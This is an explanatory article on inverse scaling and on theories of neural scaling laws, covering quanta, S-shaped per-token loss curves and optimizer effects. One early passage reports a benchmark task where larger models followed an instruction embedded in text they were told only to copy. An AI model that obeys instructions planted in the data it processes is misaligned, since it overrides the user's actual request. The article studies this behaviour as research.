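A model that repeats a common error in logic may be predicting human writing correctly, because people often make that error. Learning the error could therefore lower its loss on ordinary text while making its answers worse. The "fonder" mistake, however, is a prediction error, because the prompt makes "heavy" the right continuation and the model gives too much weight to what usually follows the preceding words.

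Ten of the tasks compare the probabilities of a few possible answers. The eleventh, Prompt Injection, measures the loss on the correct continuation, so its results are the closest to a per-token loss curve. The model must repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them, and one of the sentences contains an instruction. The loss fell as training compute grew to about 10^21 operations, then rose as compute grew further. McKenzie and colleagues think that small models could not do the task at all, medium-sized ones copied the pattern of the examples, and large ones began to follow the instruction they should have ignored.

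Performance also changed direction within single training runs. In one family of models, accuracy on a task that requires breaking a repeating pattern dropped sharply at around a billion training tokens in all but the smallest model. On another task, which requires copying a sentence exactly, including its mistake, the largest model's accuracy switched between rising and falling several times.

### Trends that reverse

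Tests of Google's PaLM soon showed that many of these trends don't continue. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested versions of PaLM with up to 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. On six of the eleven tasks, performance fell with size and then rose again, which the paper calls U-shaped scaling. Performance kept falling on four tasks and rose throughout on the other.

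Wei and colleagues' explanation is that each task contains an easier "distractor" task. In the beagle question, the distractor task is to say what a beagle is, ignoring the "not". Small models can do neither task and answer more or less at random. Medium-sized models do the easier one, so they are consistently wrong, and large models do the real one. Wei and colleagues did not test this directly, but it fits the fact that small models often scored close to chance and larger ones well below it.

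On several of the six tasks with U-shaped curves, PaLM's largest version was still no better than its smallest, so a U-shaped curve doesn't mean that the largest model does well. With one solved example in the prompt, the four remaining tasks no longer showed inverse scaling. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, models of every size got almost all of the questions about John's pet right.

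More recent models do well on some of the original tasks. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine of them on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, which can reason at length before answering. All three models scored above 98% on the logic task, and most were nearly perfect on the two tasks with misleading examples. Longer reasoning mostly helped or made no difference. On the task with altered quotations, though, Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it. The experiment varied the length of the reasoning, not the size of the model, so it doesn't show whether smaller versions of these models would do better.

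Strong habits learned from memorised text have lasted longer. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People answered 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones correctly.

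The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of every riddle to see whether it could recite the rest. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that memorisation is the cause. But none of the models used extended reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a much smaller gap between original and altered riddles than the others, so this failure is not inevitable in a capable model.

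Direct comparisons between larger and smaller models still find inverse scaling in a minority of cases. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems, between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark, on which larger open models do worse. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) re-tests models that take both images and text on 375 cases in which the smaller model had done better. With step-by-step reasoning, the smaller model kept a clear lead in 96 cases, and the larger one moved ahead in 101. Some of that change might have happened without the reasoning, because a search through thousands of results for cases where the larger model did worse will pick up some flukes, and these tend to disappear in a second test.

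### How to tell the causes apart

The most useful check is to average the loss over many instances of the same kind. In the example with A and B, the large model has the lower loss on average, but the small model would have the lower loss in about 8% of samples of 100 instances, those in which B appears three or more times. With samples of 1,000 instances, the small model would almost never have the lower loss.

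Researchers have to choose the instances by context, without looking at which token came next. If they collected only the places where B followed, the loss would rise for both the large model and the overconfident model. Grouping tokens by a property of the token itself, such as rarity or part of speech, can cause a milder version of the same problem.

Repeating the training with new random seeds can rule out chance as the cause of a rise. Chang and colleagues found that peaks and dips in a token's loss curve often recurred across runs, and Wang and colleagues show examples in which the loss on the same token falls at a similar time in three separate runs. A rise that appears in only one run probably comes from the initial weights or the order of the data. A rise that recurs must have a more stable cause, but the model could equally have learned correctly that the token is unlikely or picked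 up a misleading pattern, since it learns both from the text. Comparing models of different sizes may help to separate misleading patterns from a lack of capacity. Rises caused by a lack of capacity should shrink in larger models, while the tendency to follow a misleading pattern, such as reciting a famous quotation, can become stronger, at least up to a point.

The clearest test is to compare the model's probabilities with the true ones. Nobody knows the true probabilities for ordinary text, but researchers can generate data from a process whose probabilities they know. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) ran a similar test with forecasts. They simulated epidemics in which cases grow exponentially until a public health measure brings them down, showed models the rising part as a list of numbers, and asked for a range of future values. More capable models made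 worse forecasts, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. When the numbers grew linearly before a similar drop, the correlation was +0.61.

Every simulated epidemic ended in a decline, so this test resembles looking only at the places where B followed. A model that correctly estimated how often growth continues could still score badly. The drop alone can't explain the result, because the straight-line series had one too. Merrill and colleagues ran a stronger test on real measles records from US states between 1928 and 1962. They used every season with enough data (1,339 series), whether the outbreak was severe or mild. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41), mainly because their upper estimates were too high. Averaging over all those seasons makes it much more likely that the 20-week result reflects a real error.

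The result also depended on how the forecasts were scored. In simulated strategy games, more capable models did worse on a score that covers the whole range of possible values (correlation −0.42), but better on one that covers only whether a value will pass a given threshold (+0.45). Naming the country and start date of a real COVID-19 series in the prompt also changed the correlation, from −0.49 to +0.39, but naming the country and period made no difference for episodes of hyperinflation.

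## How could many sudden steps add up to a smooth curve?

Sudden steps can add up to a power law only if later steps remove less loss than earlier ones. Michaud and colleagues propose that models learn widely used skills first and rarer ones later, so each new skill improves fewer predictions than the one before.

### The quantization model

Michaud and colleagues call an indivisible piece of knowledge or skill a *quantum* (plural *quanta*). A quantum might be a single fact, or the ability to continue a numbered list. Their theory, the quantization model, rests on three hypotheses:

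- Prediction breaks down into a list of separate quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or not, and its loss depends only on which ones it has learned.
- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others. A well-trained model learns the most useful ones first, so scaling up means getting further down the same list.
- The frequencies with which predictions use the quanta follow a power law.

If k is a quantum's place in the list, the share of predictions that use it is

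p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

The Riemann zeta function, ζ(α+1), is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all positive integers k. Dividing by it makes the shares add up to 1. With α = 0.4, ζ(1.4) is about 3.11, so 32% of predictions use quantum 1, 1.3% use quantum 10 and 0.05% use quantum 100.

The derivation also assumes that every prediction is *monogenic*, meaning that it depends on a single quantum. The loss on a prediction is b before the model learns the relevant quantum and a afterwards. (Here a is a loss, not the scaling axis.) For a model that has learned the first n quanta, the expected loss is

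L_n = a·(p₁ + … + p_n) + b·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

Because the shares add up to 1, this is the same as

L_n − a = (b − a) · Σ p_k, summed over all k > n

The reducible loss is therefore proportional to the share of predictions that use a quantum the model has not learned. For large n, the sum of k^(−(α+1)) beyond n is close to the area under that curve from n to infinity, which is n^(−α)/α. This gives

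L_n − a ≈ (b − a) / (α·ζ(α+1)) · n^(−α)

With α = 0.4 and b − a = 1, the reducible loss falls from 1 to about 0.128 after 100 quanta and 0.051 after 1,000. The first 100 quanta remove about 0.872 of it, and the next 900 together remove only about 0.077.

Real skills would not all reduce the loss by the same amount, so Michaud and colleagues tried other assumptions. If learning a quantum multiplies the probability of the correct token by a fixed factor, the loss curve is still a power law. If an untrained model predicts each token from its overall frequency, and learning the quantum brings the loss to zero, the curve is only approximately a power law because it includes a logarithmic correction.

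### From quanta to parameters, data and steps

Nobody can count the quanta in a language model, so the theory also needs a separate assumption to link n to each quantity that developers control.

| Scaling axis | Assumption | Quanta learned | Exponent of the loss | Exponent if α = 0.4 | Increase that halves the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | Every quantum takes up the same number of parameters | Proportional to N | α | 0.4 | 5.7 times |
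| Data, D, with repeated passes | A model learns a quantum if the training set has at least τ examples that use it | Proportional to D^(1/(α+1)) | α/(α+1) | 0.286 | 11.3 times |
| Training steps, S, on fresh data | The steps needed to learn a quantum are inversely proportional to its frequency | Proportional to S^(1/(α+1)) | α/(α+1) | 0.286 | 11.3 times |

A training set of D examples contains about D·p_k that use quantum k. Learning a quantum takes τ such examples, so the last quantum the model can learn, n, satisfies D·p_n = τ. Since p_n is proportional to n^(−(α+1)), n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and substituting this into n^(−α) gives a data exponent of α/(α+1). The loss falls more slowly with data than with parameters because rarer quanta help with fewer predictions and take more data to learn. Going from 100 quanta to 1,000 takes 10 times as many parameters but 25 times as much data.

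Each row assumes that the other resources are plentiful. In this theory, parameters and data limit the number of quanta separately, but in practice developers can partly make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the same derivation to motivate a formula in which the two limits act together. Training on the same text again does not supply new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on the amount of unique text.

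### An artificial task with 500 skills

To find out whether neural networks can behave this way, Michaud and colleagues built a task called *multitask sparse parity*. Each input is a string of 600 zeros and ones. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is a 1, and its position determines which of 500 subtasks the network must do. Each subtask is to decide whether the number of ones among three particular bits of the remaining 100 is odd or even. The network has to learn which three bits matter. Using only two of them doesn't help, because the third is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Until the network has found all three, it can do no better than chance on that subtask, which gives a loss of 1 bit.

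The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with α = 0.4. Each network had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons and trained for up to 200,000 steps, with 20,000 examples per step. Separate experiments varied the size of the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples.

On each subtask, the loss stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different points for different subtasks, roughly in order of frequency, and the mean loss followed a smooth power law on all three axes. The order was least regular when the number of parameters varied, possibly because a small network's random starting values influence which subtasks it learns.

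The exponents did not all match the theory. For training steps, the measured exponent was about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29. Rare subtasks took fewer steps to learn than expected. The number of steps was proportional to p_k^(−0.81) rather than p_k^(−1), but accounting for this raises the predicted exponent only to about 0.35. Part of the remaining difference probably comes from the list of subtasks ending at 500. Once a network has learned 100 subtasks, an endless list would leave about twice as much loss as a list of 500, so the loss falls faster on the shorter list.

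The experiment shows that steps can produce a smooth power law in a real network. But the researchers built the separate skills and the power law into the data, so the result can't show that language works the same way.

### How sudden each step has to be

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, replaced the network with a model simple enough to solve exactly. It already contains the correct function for each subtask and only has to adjust how strongly it applies each one. The strength of a skill is the product of two parameters, and growth in either one speeds up growth in the other. At time T, the strength of skill k as a fraction of its full value is

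R_k(T)/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R_k(0) − 1)·e^(−2η·p_k·S·T))

where S is the full strength, R_k(0) is the starting strength and η is the learning rate. The curve is S-shaped. If a skill starts at 0.1% of its full strength, most of the early training produces little visible change, and then the skill goes from 10% to 90% while the total training time less than doubles.

Nam and colleagues fitted their model to a neural network learning a single skill, adjusting one constant for each scaling axis. The model then roughly predicted when a network with five skills would learn each one as training time, data or parameters increased. The network took longer to finish learning each skill than the model predicted, because several neurons contributed to each skill and some learned more slowly than others. The model also gives the same three exponents as the quantization model, plus a fourth, α/(α+2), for the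 best use of a fixed amount of compute. This fourth exponent is 0.167 when α is 0.4.

They then replaced each product of two parameters with a single parameter. In this version, a skill's strength grows as 1 − e^(−η·p_k·T), so every skill starts to improve immediately, without a sudden jump. Going from 10% to 90% of its full strength takes a 22-fold increase in training time, but the exponents are exactly the same.

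This happens because, in both versions, progress on a skill depends only on its frequency multiplied by the training time. With α = 0.4, predictions use skill 200 about 2.6 times less often than skill 100. After training for 2.6 times as long, skill 200 therefore reaches the point where skill 100 was, skill 20 reaches the point where skill 10 was, and so on. The reducible loss falls to 76% of its earlier value, whether each skill improves suddenly or gradually. In these models, the power law comes from the skill frequencies and doesn't require sudden steps.

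Both versions have the skills built in. In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) analysed a two-layer network that has to learn them by imitating a second network, whose many neurons differ in importance. They proved that the first network learns each of those neurons abruptly, while its total error falls along a smooth power law.

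### How the optimizer changes the timing

Whether a skill used a tenth as often takes ten times as long to learn depends on the optimizer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Physics of Skill Learning* with their Geometry model. In this model, each skill is a direction in the space of possible parameter values, and the skill's level is how far training has moved the parameters in that direction.

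With ordinary gradient descent, the gradient for a skill is proportional to the skill's frequency, p_k, so learning time is roughly proportional to 1/p_k. SignGD uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount. At first, the common skill's gradient is so much larger that it determines nearly all the signs. Once the model has learned the common skill, that gradient almost disappears. The rare skill's gradient then determines the signs, and the model learns that skill with full-sized steps. With two skills, the rare one takes about twice as long to learn as the common one, however rare it is. Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, falls between gradient descent and SignGD.

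Liu and colleagues call this the *Domino effect*, because each skill starts to improve when the previous one is complete. Their Domino model is the extreme case, in which skills come strictly one after another and each takes the same time. Learning n skills then takes time proportional to n, which makes the exponent for training steps α instead of α/(α+1). With α = 0.4, that is 0.4 rather than 0.286. (The paper defines its α as one larger than the α used here.)

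They trained networks on multitask sparse parity with several settings of Adam. The settings that worked best tended to give exponents between those predicted by the quantization model and the Domino model. The slope of an average loss curve can therefore change with the optimizer, even when the skills and their frequencies stay the same.

The Geometry model also allows skills to interfere. When there are more skills than parameters, their directions have to overlap, and progress on one skill can undo progress on another. In simulations, the model never learned some skills and became worse than random guessing at others. The original quantization model has no interference, because learning another quantum never raises the loss on any prediction. It needs an addition like this to explain rises in loss that come from competition between examples.

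Interference changes the exponents as well. In a simulation of 1,000 skills with frequencies proportional to 1/k, the exponent for parameters was about 0.34, while the quantization model gives zero for these frequencies. Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted an exponent of about 0.34 to real language models, but one matching number is weak evidence that skills in language models overlap in this way.

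### Skills that depend on other skills

The quantization model treats quanta as independent, so frequency alone determines the order in which models learn them. Michaud and colleagues note that a hierarchy might be more realistic, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) makes a similar criticism.

Liu and colleagues tested a simple case of dependence with three equally common parity tasks. Two tasks used two bits each, and the third used all four of those bits, so a network could solve it by combining the answers to the other two. The network began to learn the third task just after it had mastered the others. When the researchers changed the third task to use four unrelated bits, the network learned it much later. Task frequency and the number of bits were the same in both versions, so neither can explain the difference.

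Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, put dependence into the theory by giving each unlearned quantum a priority:

priority = p / κ

p is the share of examples that need the quantum, and κ is how hard the quantum is to learn given what the model already knows. Learning one quantum can lower κ for another, so that the other is learned sooner. In the paper's experiment with 64 independent parity tasks, networks mostly learned common tasks first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. The drop in the average loss was about 23 times broader than the drop on a typical task.

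In another experiment, some tasks built on the answers to simpler "parent" tasks. When both kinds were about equally common, networks learned the parents first. When the dependent tasks were five times as common, networks learned most of them before their parents, apparently by finding a direct solution. So networks can learn the same skills in a different order when the training data changes.

A hierarchy could also explain why the frequencies follow a power law. Minniti and colleagues suggest that language requires a few basic skills, such as recognising a noun phrase, and many specialised ones that build on them. If each further level of specialisation multiplies the total number of skills by 10, and the new skills are 25 times rarer than those one level before, the frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4. This explanation assumes a shape for the hierarchy instead of assuming the frequencies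 directly, and nobody has measured that shape for language.

### Predictions that need several skills

Many predictions in real text probably rely on more than one skill. To finish "The capital of the country north of Spain is", a model has to know some geography and recognise that the next word should name a city. Michaud and colleagues call such predictions *polygenic*. The shape of the loss curves depends on how the skills combine.

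If each quantum lowers the loss by a fixed amount wherever it is useful, regardless of which other quanta the model has learned, the contributions still add up separately and the average loss follows the same power law. The loss on a token that uses one quantum drops once, while the loss on a token that uses 50 drops in many small steps and looks gradual. A task also improves abruptly if the quanta it needs are close together in the list, and gradually if they are far apart.

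This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because a sum of enough small steps can approximate almost any falling curve. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They accept that treating learning as smooth could be simpler than assuming that most predictions depend on many hidden steps.

Loss can also fall in steps when a network learns only part of a task at first. Minniti and colleagues trained a network on tasks that combine two parities, where the answer is 0 if both parities are 1 and 1 otherwise. A network that has learned only how often each answer occurs has a loss of 0.81 bits. Learning one of the parities lowers the average loss to 0.5 bits, because the answer is always 1 when that parity is 0 and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when that parity is 1. On one such task, the loss stayed near 0.5 bits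 for a while, then fell sharply when the network learned the other parity.

A harder case is a prediction that fails unless the model has every skill it needs. The table below compares predictions that need one quantum with predictions that need ten, using α = 0.4 and assuming each needed quantum is an independent draw from the same list of frequencies.

| Quanta learned | Failures if one quantum is needed | Failures if all ten are needed |
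|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.8% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 2.0% | 18% |
| 100,000 | 0.8% | 8% |

Failures on predictions that need one quantum fall by 60% with every tenfold increase, following a power law. Failures on predictions that need ten quanta fall by 45% at first and 58% by the last row, approaching the same power law only once they are rare. On a text with many such predictions, the average loss would therefore bend away from a straight line on logarithmic axes at small scales.

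### Power laws that need no steps

The quantization model gives different curves if the frequencies of quanta do not follow a power law. If all quanta were equally common, nearly all of them would be learned at about the same training set size, and the average loss would drop once. If each quantum were half as common as the one before, learning one more would halve the reducible loss, so the loss would fall exponentially with the number of parameters. But each extra quantum would take twice as much data, so the loss would halve with every doubling of the data, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. So even if quanta exist, a power law in data does not show that their frequencies follow a power law.

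In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found that loss can follow power laws even when the training data contain none. They trained small transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 random links. The walk is equally likely to follow any link from its current point, and most points have a similar number of links. The power laws had average exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data, and exponential curves fitted the loss much less well.

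Simple counting shows how a power law in data can arise without steps. Estimating the probability of each link by counting how often the walk used it would give a reducible loss roughly proportional to 1/D, because the estimates would become more precise gradually, without sudden jumps. The transformers' loss fell more slowly with data than this, so counting alone does not explain the exponent of 0.75. Treating each link as a quantum would not work well here, because the links are about equally common and the theory would predict a single drop.

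In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) derived power laws from linear regression, which fits data with a weighted sum. Their artificial data vary a lot in a few directions and progressively less in the others, following a power law. The regression receives random combinations of these directions as inputs. With more examples and inputs, it captures more of the low-variation directions, and it can capture any of them partially. The loss falls as a power law in either quantity until the other becomes the bottleneck.

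Unlike the transformers trained on random walks, these regressions need a power law in the data to produce a scaling law. When the data varied equally in every direction, the simplest version of the model had no scaling law. Other theories start from the geometry of the data. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) draws on results about how closely a model can approximate a smooth surface as the approximation becomes finer.

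Theories with and without steps both predict a smooth power law for average loss, so observing one is not evidence for either. Deciding between them requires loss curves for individual tokens, and even a sharp drop on one token could be noise. Michaud and colleagues suggest training several models of each size with different random seeds and checking whether the average loss on such a token still falls sharply. Researchers would also need to look at each seed's curve separately, because if the drop came at a slightly different model size for each seed, the average could look gradual even though every curve had a step.

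## Do real language models learn individual tokens in steps?

Researchers disagree about the shape of individual tokens' loss curves. Michaud and colleagues found sudden drops on some tokens and gradual improvement on most. Wang and colleagues concluded that the loss on a token typically falls in one short step. A study of the open OLMo-2 models found no common shape, though a power law fits many of the curves well.

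### Sudden and gradual tokens in Pythia

If the quantization model is right, the Pythia tokens whose loss drops at a single model size are monogenic and the majority, which improve at several sizes, are polygenic, with a continuous range between the two. Michaud and colleagues published curves for extreme examples of each kind, which show that both exist but not how common each is.

The seven Pythia models are also widely spaced in size. Each has on average about 2.6 times as many parameters as the one before, so a loss that drops between two of them may have fallen gradually over that range. There was also only one training run per size, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that noise could explain some of the sharp drops. If a token's seven losses were pure noise, the three smallest models would have the three highest losses in one case out of 35. In a sample of ten million such tokens,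 nearly 300,000 curves would go from high to low by chance.

Michaud and colleagues also measured how the mean loss of the Pythia models fell during training, and found exponents between 0.037 and 0.06. The quantization model gives 0.077 for training steps if the exponent for parameters is 0.083. The measured exponents are lower than this prediction, whereas in the artificial parity task the measured exponent was higher than predicted. They compared their theory with exponents from earlier studies too, but judged the data too messy to support or contradict it.

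### Grouping tokens by their gradients

The quantization model would be easier to test if researchers could list the quanta in a real model. Michaud and colleagues tried to find some by comparing the gradients of the model's loss on different predictions. Two gradients should point in similar directions if the model uses the same internal parts for both predictions, and should have little similarity if it uses different parts.

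They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with probability above 0.9, leaving out those it could have copied from a matching three-token sequence earlier in the text. They computed the gradient for each token, measured the angle between every pair of gradients, and used a standard clustering method to group tokens whose gradients pointed in similar directions.

Many of the 400 groups made sense. One contained different numbers, each the next in a numbered list. Most groups contained occurrences of a single token, usually predicted for the same reason. In a small model trained on simple children's stories, one group was "time" after "Once upon a" and another was the comma after phrases like "One day".

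If the groups correspond to quanta, the theory also predicts that the size of the k-th largest group should be proportional to k^(−1.083), given the exponent of 0.083 for parameters. Between the 100th and the 1,000th group, the measured exponent was about −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so they consider this rough agreement.

This estimate is very rough. An exponent of −1.24 ± 0.2 means α could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. Doubling the parameters would remove 3% of the reducible loss at the low end of that range and 26% at the high end. When the researchers tried the method on the parity task, where they had set the true exponent to −1.4, it gave about −1.1. That error of about 0.3 is nearly twice the gap between −1.24 and −1.083.

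The groups are also not evidence that the skills are separate, because this clustering method returns as many groups as the researcher specifies, whether or not the data has natural divisions. It also puts each token in exactly one group, which assumes that every token is monogenic, but the loss curves suggest that most are not.

### An S-curve for every token

Wang and colleagues collected far more data, from more than 110 training runs of models with 290 million to 6 billion parameters, on 1 to 300 billion tokens. They argue that the power law in average loss comes from differences in when the model learns each token, rather than from the training process as a whole or from a power law in each token's own loss.

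To each token's loss they fitted the curve

ℓᵢ(a) ≈ ℓᵢ(post) + Δᵢ · [1 − σ(λᵢ·(a − τᵢ))]

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the S-shaped sigmoid function and a is the position on the scaling axis. The loss starts on a high plateau, drops by Δᵢ in total and settles at ℓᵢ(post). The *learning time* τᵢ is the point where half of the drop is over, and λᵢ sets how sharp it is. Going from 10% to 90% of the drop takes a distance of 4.4/λᵢ along the axis.

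Suppose a token's loss drops from 3 nats to 1, with a learning time of 50,000 steps and a λ of 0.2 per thousand steps. The loss is 2.8 nats at step 39,000, 2.0 at step 50,000 and 1.2 at step 61,000. A smaller λ would spread the same drop over more of the run. Δᵢ can also be negative in the fit, which means the loss rises.

### From single drops to the average

When a token's loss follows an S-curve, the rate at which it falls forms a bump centred on the token's learning time. Wang and colleagues call this bump the token's *learning pulse*. Its area is the total drop Δᵢ, and its peak is Δᵢ·λᵢ/4. The *learning-time spectrum* p(τ) is the distribution of learning times over all tokens.

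They then line up all the pulses at their centres and average them, which gives a typical pulse g. If every token had this pulse, the rate at which the average loss falls would be

L′(a) ≈ (p ∗ g)(a)

The star stands for convolution, which here places a copy of the pulse at every token's learning time and averages the copies. The average loss falls fastest where many learning times are close together.

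In a small example with 100 tokens, the loss on each token falls by 2 nats in total. It falls by 0.5 nats in the period before the token's learning time, 1 nat in the period that contains that time, and 0.5 nats in the period after. The learning time is in period 1 for 48 tokens, period 2 for 24, period 3 for 16 and period 4 for 12. In period 3, the loss falls by 1 nat on each of the 16 tokens from that period, by the last 0.5 nats on each of the 24 from period 2, and by the first 0.5 nats on each of the 12 from period 4. These drops add up to 34 nats, so the mean loss falls by 0.34 nats.

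| Period | Tokens with this learning time | Fall in mean loss | Fall if each token drops all at once | Fall if learning times are evenly spread (25 per period) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 48 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 24 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.125 |

Spreading the learning times evenly changes the average loss over its whole course, while making each drop sudden changes it much less, especially after period 1. A match between the formula and real data would therefore support the view that timing matters more than the shape of each drop, but it would provide little evidence about how sudden the drops are.

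### Results on real text

The formula matched on all three axes. In the main run, Wang and colleagues used 300 billion tokens of Chinese, English, mathematics and code. The models in the data experiment had 290 million parameters, and those in the size experiment each trained on 10 billion tokens. In all three experiments, the mean of the fitted S-curves followed the actual loss closely. The spectrum of learning times roughly followed a power law, with many early times and a long tail of late ones. Together, the spectrum and the shared pulse reproduced the rate at which the average loss fell.

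They repeated the analysis on a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. This model had only 19 million parameters and was trained on 3 billion tokens. They measured agreement with R², the share of the variation in the actual rate of fall that the reconstruction accounts for.

| Training text | Tokenizer | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | Qwen 2 | 0.955 |
| Different mixture | Qwen 2 | 0.971 |
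| StarCoder data | Qwen 2 | 0.988 |
| StarCoder data | DeepSeek V3 | 0.955 |

These reconstructions fit the average well, but errors on individual tokens largely cancel in the mean, so a reconstruction can be accurate even if an S-curve is the wrong shape for most tokens.

The fitted drops were also smaller than the word "learned" suggests. The median was 0.815, which in nats means that the probability of the correct token slightly more than doubles. For example, it might rise from 0.01 to 0.023, which someone using the model would not notice.

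Drops were similar across seven kinds of text, with median sizes from 0.79 to 0.86 and median sharpness from 0.26 to 0.36. The average pulse for each kind of text had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with the overall average, where 1 means the same shape. But cosine similarity can be high even when shapes differ. For example, it is 0.96 for two bell curves with the same centre when one is 50% wider than the other. Averaging thousands of pulses also hides differences between individual tokens.

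The timing did differ. Tokens from books, papers and general web pages had the earliest learning times on average, while those from reasoning text and code had late ones. Frequent tokens were learned before rare ones. Wang and colleagues also measured the shortest context that gave 90% of the full-context performance for each token instance, and tokens that needed more context had later learning times.

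Theories of how models learn skills predict different pulse widths. In the solvable model of Nam and colleagues, a rare skill starts to improve later and takes longer to learn, so doubling the learning time doubles the width of the drop. Wang and colleagues sorted tokens into 40 groups by learning time and found similar pulses in early and late groups. This is closer to the Domino model, in which every skill takes the same time to learn.

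One hypothesis is that the loss on a token drops only when the model has learned the last of the patterns needed to predict it. The loss on a token that depends on five patterns would then drop once. In the additive version of the quantization model, it would drop five times, once for each pattern. That version better fits the Pythia tokens whose loss drops at several model sizes.

### A test with arithmetic

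In ordinary text, nobody can set the difficulty of each token in advance. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a small transformer on an artificial task called Mano, in which the model works out a chain of additions, subtractions and multiplications modulo 23. Longer chains are harder. The loss counted only the answer, so each example contributed one token.

One training set contained equal numbers of chains of every length from 1 to 10. The model learned the short chains first and the long ones last. Its average loss fell nearly in a straight line instead of following a power law, as the formula implies when learning times are evenly spread. In another training set, the frequency of chains of each length was roughly proportional to the inverse square of the length. The spectrum and the shared pulse again reproduced the rate at which the loss fell.

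The loss on most answer tokens started near the same high value (guessing blindly among 23 answers gives a loss of 3.14 nats), stayed there, and then fell almost to zero. The drops varied in size and width, but neither was strongly related to when the token was learned. After alignment, a single shape accounted for 86% of the variation among the pulses.

This is the paper's best evidence for steps, but it comes from a task where steps are likely. Each problem has one right answer, and a model that gets most of a long chain right may still get no better at predicting that answer. In ordinary text, several continuations are often reasonable, and partial knowledge usually helps. For example, a model that can predict only that the next word is a city can rule out most of its vocabulary.

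### Training on text the model is ready to learn

Wang and colleagues also used learning times to speed up training. They trained a 290-million-parameter model, estimated learning times for a billion candidate tokens, and scored each passage by the share of its tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then resumed training from step 2,000 with more high-scoring passages and fewer low-scoring ones. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture.

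The gains were larger in the arithmetic task. The researchers resumed training at steps 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000, and shifted 10 percentage points of the training mixture from examples the model had learned early to examples it was about to learn. The model then reached the target loss 2.3, 3.4 and 5.6 times sooner. The drops in loss came earlier but were no bigger. Examples that the model learned long before or long after the current step helped little.

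In another arithmetic experiment, Wang and colleagues tested what the remaining data contributed by replacing 5% of the training examples with wrong answers. Replacing examples that the original run never learned made almost no difference over the next 10,000 steps. Replacing examples that the model had learned early made it forget some of what it had learned, but its loss then fell at about the same rate as before.

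The model also learned arithmetic problems in a fairly similar order whether the training mixture had equal numbers of each chain length or more short chains. Across 5,955 problems, the two orders had a correlation of 0.87, though they matched less closely for problems learned late.

These experiments show that the timing is real and useful, but not that the drops are steps, because choosing text on which the loss is about to fall could work just as well if it falls gradually. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues fitted a *power law* instead of an S-curve to the loss on each passage, predicted which passages would improve most, and kept adjusting the mixture during training. The speed-up was 12%, about the same as before.

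### Evidence for gradual curves

*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, reaches a different conclusion about single tokens. The researchers trained OLMo-2 models on several amounts of text and recorded the loss on each validation token at successive checkpoints. The curves varied widely, were often noisy, and had no obvious formula in common, though a power law fit a substantial fraction of them well. The familiar smooth scaling law appeared only when the researchers averaged over enough tokens, and the fit improved quickly as they added more.

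This contradicts the claim that tokens generally have the same step-like curve, but it is consistent with the claim that the average loss depends on when different tokens improve. Both studies find that the average loss follows a clean power law, but the loss on individual tokens does not always.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect gradual improvement. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To make one token nearly certain, its score has to be far above the others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, studied a one-layer network with 128 possible outputs learning to match target probabilities of this kind. Let β be the spread of the network's scores. While β is large but still far below its target,

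loss ∝ 1/β and gradient ∝ 1/β²

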